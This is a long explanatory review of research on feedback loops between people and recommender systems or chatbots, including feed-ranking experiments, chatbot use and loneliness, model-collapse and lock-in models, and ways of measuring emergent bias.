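Hostile posts in a feed make people angrier and sadder as they read, and slightly colder towards the other political party. But experiments have found little evidence that a feed's ranking has a lasting effect on well-being. There is more evidence that chatbots have lasting effects. In one of the largest trials so far, daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier.

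A user's passing moods, feelings towards other groups and lasting well-being could each influence what a system shows her next. An angry user may reply to more posts. A user who has come to despise the other party may click on posts attacking it for months, whatever her mood. A lonely user may spend more evenings with a chatbot, which gives the system more of her behaviour to learn from and leaves her less time for friends.

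### Emotional contagion on Facebook

Emotional contagion is the spread of an emotion from one person to another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested it on 689,003 Facebook users in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed one group of users fewer posts with positive words and another group fewer posts with negative words. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random.

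Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words made up 0.1 percentage points less of what they wrote, and negative words 0.04 points more. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words made up 0.07 points less, and positive words 0.06 points more. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest of these changes amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. The researchers argued that tiny effects matter on a platform of Facebook's size, but tiny changes can add up to a large total without anyone feeling noticeably worse.

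The experiment also measured words instead of feelings. The software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so "I'm not happy" could count. People may also adjust their tone without a change in mood. For example, someone who has just read a friend's bad news might hold back a joke. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that mimicry alone can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words, but tact could explain it.

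The users did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent, and Cornell University's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its rules because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on consent, but wrote that its data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

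Researchers can also study emotional contagion without altering anyone's feed. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain changed the emotional tone of people's Facebook updates and of updates by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed Twitter users for a week without manipulating their feeds, citing ethical concerns. Both studies still judged emotion by what people wrote, and neither tested how ranking affects contagion.

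### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues obtained participants' consent and asked them directly how they felt. Their experiment was published in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to score the posts in their "For You" feed on X and reordered them before they appeared. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.

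In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day experiment. The extension did not change their feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The table shows how each group differed from its control group on scales from 0 to 100.

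| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, while using X | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using X | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The changes in warmth after the experiment are equivalent to three years or slightly more of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. They did not differ detectably between the parties. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the group that saw fewer hostile posts.

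Both groups changed by similar amounts, although one saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23% more. This may be chance, or it may be because the extension added posts that matched the reader's politics, which probably attacked mainly the other side.

The figures for anger and sadness probably overstate the change in people's average mood. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the extension placed its questions just after the position of a hostile post, so people in the control group answered soon after scrolling past one. In the survey after the experiment, neither group's emotions differed significantly from its control group's. The researchers concluded that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. But that survey could easily have missed a small difference, because it asked people to recall, on a five-point scale, how often they had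 felt each emotion on social media over the past week.

Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The average effect across all users would probably be smaller. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who also cautioned against applying results from one platform or period to another.

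### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

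On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, meaning they felt they needed it and were distressed without it. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start.

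But participants chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more because she was lonely. The trial therefore doesn't show that the extra minutes caused the loneliness.

This choice also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text. But the expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people who spent about six minutes a day therefore matches typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen users of text, which could make the voice look better than it is.

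In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Compared with the rest, the people asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that they still found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations might prolong brooding and make people less inclined to go out.

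Thinking about personal matters every day might make people feel lonelier even without a chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with a better comparison for testing this. The trial assigned 296 new university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry each day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

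In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after the break ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some participants asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so a chatbot may displace human contact even when people don't use it as a companion.

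Fewer people in the one-day group completed the trial's final survey (74% compared with 86%), which could distort the comparison if lonelier people were more likely to drop out. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. They found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader well-being.

Other trials have found no harm, or even a benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, which found that a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games, and that the games were more habit-forming. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with a person. Someone could feel less lonely after a conversation but still become lonelier over a month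 if the conversations replace time with friends.

The pleasure of talking to a chatbot can also fade while the desire for it grows. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. People initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The boost to their mood faded too. Yet compared with people who used the cold versions, those who used the warm ones felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more interested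 in having an AI companion in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the model less over time but wanted it more. That figure alone is weak evidence of dependency, because about a quarter of people would fit this pattern if their ratings drifted up and down at random. Comparing versions of the model is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

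### Why changing a feed may not change well-being

Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being when they switched X's algorithm on or off. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media socialised more offline and reported higher well-being. The time people spend on a platform may therefore matter more than the order of the posts. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one cut people's time on Facebook and Instagram by only about a fifth, so any benefit from changing the feed would probably be much smaller than the benefit of leaving the platform.

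A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. If ranking lowered the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would fall by 0.01 SD, too little for any of these experiments to detect. CFG's think tank report *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that people with depression or anxiety are at particular risk, because a recommender can respond to their interest in distressing posts by showing them more of them.

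The report gives the example of Molly Russell, who died from self-harm at 14. The inquest concluded that she had been suffering from the negative effects of online content. In her last six months, platforms had shown her more than 2,100 items about depression, self-harm and suicide, including some she had not looked for. Her case can't show how often such harm occurs, and an average across mostly healthy adults could miss it. Researchers would need to recruit enough people with depression to measure the effect on them separately.

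### Do people's feelings change what the system shows next?

These experiments mainly test whether a system changes people's feelings. The evidence for the other half of the loop, that those feelings change what the system shows, is much weaker.

Kramer and colleagues found that people wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. A platform that wants its users to post would therefore have reason to show them emotional content, especially positive posts. But people could have written less without any change in mood, since they may have had less to respond to.

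Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, likes, reposts or replies when they changed how many hostile posts people saw. Political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile ones received no more than moderate political ones. A feed that favours engagement could therefore still show people more hostility by showing them more politics, but people's anger didn't measurably strengthen the loop in this experiment. The experiment may have been too small to detect such an effect. People who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

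For chatbots, the loop may work mainly through people's habits. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. People who used chatbots more for company later became more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a change in connection. The study therefore found each half of the loop, but with different measures of loneliness.

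In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start later relied on them more for companionship, and those who used them for companionship at the start later used them more intensively. In the second survey, heavier users also spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. However, the researchers measured all three at the same time, so loneliness could have come before the heavy use.

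Training could add to this loop. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, when a warm chatbot is most appealing, so the ratings overestimate how much people will like it after a month. A developer who trains on them may make the next model warmer than its users will want in the long run. The researchers did not retrain a model to test this, but a company could train one version on ratings from first conversations and another on ratings from the same people a month later, then compare how warm the two are.

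Researchers could test the loop on X with the existing browser extension, because it receives X's own selection of posts before rearranging them. They could add hostile posts to some people's feeds for a week, then check whether X had begun to select more hostile posts for those people than for the control group.

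## What happens when whole populations and models learn from each other?

When millions of people use the same few models, the text they publish can become more biased, more uniform or both. A model favours certain phrases or views, some of its users adopt and publish them, and a developer trains the next model partly on what those users published. People can also publish a model's output without changing how they think or write, as many AI-generated posts show.

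Growing bias and shrinking diversity are separate problems. Suppose ten people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and their ratings vary around an average of 50. If a chatbot persuades all ten to answer 50, the diversity is gone but the average is still 50. If it instead raises every rating by five points, the average rises to 55 but people disagree as much as before.

### Does a bias grow from one model to the next?

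*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies models trained partly on the output of earlier models. One example is a tool that suggests tags for photographs. Some people tag their photographs by hand, others accept the tool's tags, and the developer later retrains the tool on both. Taori and Hashimoto found that the bias stays limited if the model's outputs have about the same mix as its training data, but that this isn't guaranteed if the model always gives the most likely answer.

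A hypothetical collection contains 1,000 photographs of hospital workers in which nothing visible distinguishes nurses from doctors. People have tagged 60% of them "nurse" and 40% "doctor". Each round adds 1,000 similar photographs, which a model tags. A model that always gives the most likely tag labels every new worker a nurse, just as the network trained on noisy judgements of faces gave the more common answer too often. A model that samples picks each tag at random with the probability it has learned, so it labels about 60% of the new workers nurses. The table shows the percentage of "nurse" tags in the whole collection.

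| Who tags the new photographs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, always with the likeliest tag | 60 | 80 | 87 | 90 |
| Half by that model, half by people | 60 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| Model that samples | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The percentage in the first row approaches 100%, while the one in the second levels off at 80% because people keep adding tags in the original proportions. Sampling prevents the drift but makes the tool less accurate.

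Taori and Hashimoto proved a general limit on the bias:

largest bias = δ × (m + k)/m

Here δ is the bias that training adds to whatever is already in the data, and each round people label m new examples and the model labels k. The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the data grow. If the model supplies half the new labels, the bias can reach at most 2δ, and if it supplies 80%, at most 5δ. This is the formula h/(1 − g) for a loop with a gain below 1, where the gain g is the model's share of the new labels. If people stop labelling, the gain reaches 1 and the limit disappears.

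The researchers tested this with three kinds of model. In the first test, half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. This classifier always output its most likely label, but classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly can still reproduce the mix of labels in that data. The second model labelled people in pictures of activities such as cooking. For activities that the data associated mostly with women, the true share of women was 70%, but the model initially labelled 90% of people as female, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds. For activities associated with men, it labelled more people as male over time.

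The third was a small language model, GPT-2, which completed sentences. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks in its text rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.1 in human text. When it used sampling instead, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With the first method, the text also became less toxic, so a loop can move a model away from unpleasant human habits as well as towards them.

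These experiments assume that people publish the model's outputs without selecting among them. In practice, people discard outputs they dislike, which could correct a bias or strengthen it.

Sampling also preserves the average better than diversity. A phrase that appears in one sentence in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 sentences. If it is absent, the next model can't learn it from that sample alone. Over several generations, rare material disappears first, which is part of what Shumailov and co-authors call model collapse. Keeping the original human text in the training data keeps the phrase from disappearing, though it may still become rarer.

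### Why people accept output that doesn't quite suit them

Output can become more uniform even if the model knows exactly how varied people are. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, modelled users who want to save time but also want the result to suit them. One of their examples is a journalist who writes an article with a chatbot. Her political leaning is a number, and leanings across the population follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chatbot knows the curve but not her place on it, so without instructions it writes an article at 0. She chooses how much to tell it by minimising

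expected squared distance between the article and her leaning + λ × information she gives

The number λ measures how hard it is for her to convey what she wants. She can also write the article herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort but gives her exactly the article she wants.

The model divides users into three groups. People close to the average accept the default article, people further away give instructions, and those with the most unusual leanings may write their own. If λ is 1 and everyone uses the chatbot, the researchers' formula implies that anyone within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average, or 61% of the population, accepts the default. People near the edge of this group give up the most, since they have a definite leaning but not one strong enough to be worth explaining.

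Even users who give instructions tend to get an article closer to the average than the one they would have written, because the chatbot fills the gaps with what is typical. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, its output varies less than people's preferences do. If the chatbot sampled from plausible articles instead of giving its single best guess, this effect would be smaller but would not disappear.

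A biased default spreads in the same way. If the chatbot's default is 0.2 instead of 0, everyone who accepts it publishes an article at 0.2, and those who give instructions may remove only part of the bias. The published articles are less biased on average than the chatbot, but their average bias approaches the chatbot's if giving instructions and working alone both take a lot of effort. A slight bias would be hard to detect from users' overall satisfaction, because it moves the default closer to what about half of them want and further from what the rest want.

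The researchers also simulated what happens when each new chatbot is trained on the articles written with the last one. If everyone must use the chatbot, variety drops sharply in the first round, recovers a little as users give more instructions, and then declines further. The articles end up clustered around a few positions because the chatbot treats detailed instructions as evidence that the user belongs to the nearest cluster. If people can write without it, those with unusual leanings eventually stop using it. The articles they write on their own restore variety to the training data, the chatbot becomes useful to more people again, and the cycle repeats.

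This version exaggerates the danger in one respect, because each chatbot learns only from the latest articles. It also holds people's preferences fixed, so the journalists disagree as much as ever even though they publish similar articles. Uniform output therefore doesn't prove uniform opinion.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that if people's beliefs change too, the loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs, and that opposing evidence will then have little effect.

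In their formal model, an AI and its users estimate an unknown quantity, such as how well a medicine works. Each round has three steps:

1. Everyone makes a new measurement, which contains some random error.
2. The AI combines the users' latest estimates and tells everyone the result.
3. Each user combines the AI's answer with her own measurements.

The user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains her own earlier estimate. She therefore counts some of her evidence twice and becomes too confident. The AI learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to the other users, who make the same mistake.

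Lock-in occurs if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate as much weight as one's own. The product of the number of users and the trust in each direction acts as the loop gain. If the gain is 1 or less, the estimates converge on the truth. If it is higher, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the new measurements can never outweigh the errors in the early ones. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the gain above 1.

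That makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, their number would cancel out, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The proof also counts an estimate as false unless it is exactly right. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so the model predicts unjustified certainty, not a bias towards any particular view.

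The researchers then replaced the equations with language models. GPT-4.1-Nano simulated 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model acted as an expert whose views came from reading everyone else's. The simulated people consulted it repeatedly and revised their opinions. On all four topics, opinions became less diverse and ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and the same language model simulated all of them, so the model's own tendencies may have driven the result.

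For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a website. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured the concepts' diversity by how widely they were spread across the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

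Qiu and colleagues also found that the trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model, at all three switches they could test. For the last GPT-3.5 update, however, four of the five other measures of diversity showed no significant change. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

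The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for, and people who write about fewer moral questions may not have changed their views. Even if the new version did influence its users, that would show only that the model affects people, not that people affect the model in turn.

### One global AI or several local ones

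In the lock-in model, everyone learns from the same AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares such a global system with several local ones. In this second model, each person starts with one noisy estimate of the truth and gets no further evidence. People then repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to until everyone agrees. The best possible answer is the average of all the starting estimates.

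Even without AI, the larger group has more influence than its share of the population if people listen mainly to their own group. Suppose two thirds of the population belong to the majority, and two people in the same group are five times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups. The majority then has about 76% of the influence on the final opinion, instead of 67%.

The researchers add an AI that updates as follows:

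new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current opinions

The weights represent each group's share of the training data, and a low ρ means fast updating. People mix the AI's output with the opinions they hear from others. In the example, if both groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the final opinion worse. Giving the minority extra weight can help at moderate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and can backfire when they are highly segregated.

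A developer won't know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on the AI, so the researchers looked for training weights that improve the outcome across a range of conditions. They proved that such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but that above a certain speed there are essentially none. A fast AI keeps learning from opinions it has just influenced, which already overrepresent the majority. It may still improve the outcome in a particular society, but not reliably across different ones.

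Acemoglu and colleagues compare a single global AI with local ones in a setting with two topics, where each group has first-hand knowledge of one topic. For example, hospital staff might know about waiting times and farmers about harvests. Each local AI learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group also relies on it most. The researchers prove that local AIs bring opinions on both topics closer to the truth than having no AI. If a global AI replaces the local ones, opinions on at least one topic become less accurate. The global AI uses the same weights for both topics, so favouring farmers improves its answers about harvests but worsens its answers about waiting times.

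The model's assumptions favour the local systems. People who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of zero instead of having no opinion, so including them always dilutes what the others know. A real chatbot might also learn to rely on hospital staff for one question and farmers for another, which the global AI in the model can't do. The result therefore supports matching sources to topics more than it supports building separate systems.

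### The diversity paradox

Recommender systems can widen each person's choices while narrowing the population's, a pattern that researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose ten people each listen to a different band, and a recommender leads nine of them to spend half their listening time on the tenth person's band. Those nine people each hear two bands instead of one, but the tenth person's band rises from 10% to 55% of all listening.

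Fleder and Hosanagar showed in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* that recommenders relying on past sales can reduce overall diversity even when they introduce people to products they didn't know. These systems can't recommend a product with little sales history, even if people would like it. In a later field experiment, Lee and Hosanagar similarly found that a recommender had a neutral to positive effect on the diversity of individuals' choices but reduced diversity overall.

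An experiment on Spotify found the reverse. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) compared podcast recommendations based on each user's music with recommendations of podcasts popular among demographically similar people. Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It made the average person's podcasts 11.5% less diverse, but made podcasts across the whole population 6% more diverse. The baseline probably explains much of this result, because the control group was recommended popular podcasts, which steer people towards the same few programmes.

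In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue that the apparent gain in diversity for individuals depends on when one measures it. They simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records, with eight recommenders that were retrained every month. At the end, people who followed more recommendations generally had more diverse habits than those who followed fewer. In the Amazon simulations, their combined purchases were also concentrated on fewer products. With one recommender, raising the share of choices based on recommendations from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

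But over the two years, each person's habits became less diverse by a similar amount no matter how often people followed recommendations, so the recommenders may not have caused most of the decline. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were things they had consumed before or things that were already popular, which could narrow their habits without any recommender. The diversity measure also rises when someone divides her time more evenly among the same artists, so some of the initial gain involved no new music.

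Generative AI can produce a similar split between individual and group outcomes. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance made short stories more creative but more alike. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that a shared AI agent improved individual results and reduced effort, but diversity across users fell as more people adopted it. More varied agents and closer interaction between person and agent helped preserve diversity.

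Mixing people and AI can also preserve variety. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes work by Shiiku and co-authors in which groups of AI systems started out more diverse than mixed groups but became more uniform over successive rounds. The mixed groups stayed diverse longest, apparently because people kept introducing new ideas.

### What has happened to real language so far

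The evidence for permanent lock-in, the spiral towards uniform output and the advantage of local over global AI so far comes from mathematical models and simulations. Researchers have observed an earlier step in the loop, in which people's everyday language increasingly includes words that chatbots favour.

*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that speakers in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often than expected after its release. Because speakers often read such talks from a script, the researchers also examined 1,407,131 podcast episodes. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words whose popularity had followed the same course before its release.

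*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate shift in unscripted speech towards some of the words that AI overuses, though it was weaker than the rise in writing. The study had no comparison with a world without chatbots. Some of the words may already have been spreading, as "awesome" once did, and models may have picked them up from people. Even then, models could speed up the change.

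Hiromu Yakura, who worked on the research into spoken language, warned in Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* that "humans could lose language diversity". The rise of "delve" isn't evidence of that loss by itself, because a speaker who starts using it has one more word to choose from. Diversity falls only if she and everyone else stop using the alternatives.

A word can also become more common among people without becoming more common in the next model. The podcast study found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models, although people had been saying it more often. Developers choose and filter training data and adjust models after training, so they can interrupt the loop when they notice a habit. They are less likely to correct a slight political slant that few users complain about.

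## How can emergent bias be measured?

To measure emergent bias, researchers have to vary people's behaviour and the algorithm's behaviour separately, because a platform's logs record only their combined result. Suppose a log shows that 30 of the last 100 videos a man watched were strongly partisan. He may have searched for them, the recommender may have offered him little else, or he may have clicked on a few and received many more. The log looks the same in each case. Recording what the system offered him helps, but those offers depended on his earlier clicks, which depended on earlier offers.

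### The interaction contrast

Statisticians separate two causes by measuring an outcome with both present, with each one alone and with neither. The interaction contrast is

contrast = Y(both) − Y(human factor only) − Y(algorithm factor only) + Y(neither)

where Y is the bias in each condition. The last term is there because each single-factor condition includes whatever bias exists without either factor, so the formula would otherwise subtract it once too often. If the contrast is zero, the two causes simply add up. If it is positive, they produce more bias together than their separate effects would predict.

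The experiment in which people judged arrays of faces alongside a partner has all four conditions. The algorithm factor is the signal (whether the partner's answers came from the biased network), and the human factor is how people react to the label "AI". The table, calculated from Glickman and Sharot's results, shows how many percentage points participants' own answers moved towards "more sad".

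| Source of the partner's answers | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The contrast is 6.4 − 2.5 − 3.9 + 0.9 = 0.9 points. If the effects of the two causes only added up, the bias with both would be 5.5 points, so the combination accounts for about a seventh of the 6.4 points.

Even that seventh may be due to chance, since the researchers found no significant interaction between signal and label. But the experiment was too small to rule out a large one. The published effect sizes imply a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and reliably detecting a true contrast of 0.9 points would take about 2,600 people in each group instead of 50. The contrast may also grow with exposure. In the last block of trials, the group with both the network's answers and the AI label answered "more sad" 61.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the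 group with only the network's answers and 54.6% for the group with only the label. The group with neither showed no drift and averaged 51.5%. These figures give a rough contrast of 3 points, ignoring small differences in where the groups started.

People sometimes call a bias "emergent" merely because it is larger when people work with AI than when they work with each other. The 6.4-point bias is emergent in the sense that participants didn't have it just before they encountered the network. It doesn't follow that people and the network created something that neither the signal nor the label could produce alone, since each produced a good part of the bias. Supporting that stronger claim requires a positive contrast.

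The interaction can be much stronger for a post's audience. In the earlier example of a post that spreads through repeated sharing, a 10% advantage with either people or the ranking raised the audience from 5,000 to 8,300, and both together raised it to 31,300. The contrast is nearly 20,000 viewers, almost two thirds of the final audience. Removing either advantage would therefore lose most of the audience, whereas removing the AI label in the face experiment would remove only 2.5 of the 6.4 points.

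The contrast also depends on the scale. Suppose each of two causes alone doubles a bias from 1 point to 2, and both together raise it to 4. The contrast is 1 point, because adding the two separate increases would raise the bias only to 3. Measured in ratios, there is no interaction, because doubling 1 twice gives 4. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

The four conditions are harder to create on a real platform. A person using a ranked feed combines both factors, while a person using an unranked feed involves only the human one. A program that clicks at random in a ranked feed comes close to isolating the algorithm, but the algorithm has already learned from people. Most studies cover only some of these conditions.

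### What each design can measure

| Design | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked against chronological feed | The effect of ranking on people with their existing follows | Past effects on whom they follow, and effects on what authors post |
| Reranking with a browser extension | The effect of seeing more or less of one kind of post | The effect of the platform's ranking as a whole, and people who use only phones |
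| Automated accounts | What the algorithm offers in response to scripted behaviour | What people would choose |
| Counterfactual bots | Whether recommendations are more extreme than a real person's own viewing | How that person's tastes developed |
| Exposure against engagement | Whether a difference lies in what people see or in what they choose | Where the choices and search terms came from |
| Chains of participants and models | How a bias passes from people to a model and on to other people | The social ties and incentives of a real platform |

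The feed comparisons on Facebook, Instagram and X used the first design, and the experiment that moved hostile posts on X used the second. An extension lets researchers change one feature of a feed without the platform's permission. But it can only rearrange or add to the posts the platform has selected, and that selection may change as participants behave differently.

Chains make the direction of influence clear. In the face experiment, the people who worked with the network could not have influenced those whose answers had trained it. A parallel chain without a network showed what the network added. But a chain tests a full loop only if the researchers retrain the model on the last group's answers.

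### Automated accounts and the amplification paradox

Researchers can run automated accounts that follow a script, such as always clicking on the top recommendation, and record what the platform offers. Joe Whittaker and colleagues ran three such accounts on YouTube for two weeks in early 2019. The accounts did not interact with any content in the first week, which served as a baseline. When one account then interacted mainly with far-right videos, YouTube became twice as likely to show it extreme content.

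An audit with automated accounts measures how the algorithm responds to a certain kind of behaviour. It can overstate how far real people drift, because a script has no preferences of its own. Several such audits found that following recommendations led to increasingly extreme videos, yet studies of real browsing found that people mostly reached such videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, named this contradiction the "amplification paradox" and used a simulation to explain it.

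The researchers simulated a platform with 600 users, ranging from far left to far right, and 600 items on five political topics. Far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories most resemble a given user's and offers that user 20 items based on what those ten consumed. The researchers let each user make about 60 choices to fill the system's records, then observed what the system recommended to users with almost no history.

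When these users chose at random, as a simple script does, the system showed them more and more content from both extremes, wherever they started. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items. On average, people consumed less extreme content than they would have without a recommender.

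A random click on a niche item has a large effect, probably because it matches the account with a few enthusiasts whose histories are full of similar items. Suppose three of the 20 recommendations are far-right. A script that clicks at random picks one of the three 15% of the time. A centrist who is a twentieth as likely to click on each of them as on each of the other items picks one less than 1% of the time. After 20 rounds, the script will have clicked on about three far-right items and the centrist most likely on none, so her clicks won't lead the system to recommend more of them.

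Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof, since it shows that one simple mechanism could explain the paradox. They tried only one set of parameters. The mechanism depends on how niche a topic is, so it would work just as well for videos about Japanese carpentry. The simulated users' tastes also never change, so the model can't test the fear behind many of the audits that people come to like what the system keeps showing them.

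### Counterfactual bots

Automated accounts are more informative if they start with a real person's history. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) took viewing histories from a panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans. For each of 125 people, four logged-in accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same evidence about each account's tastes.

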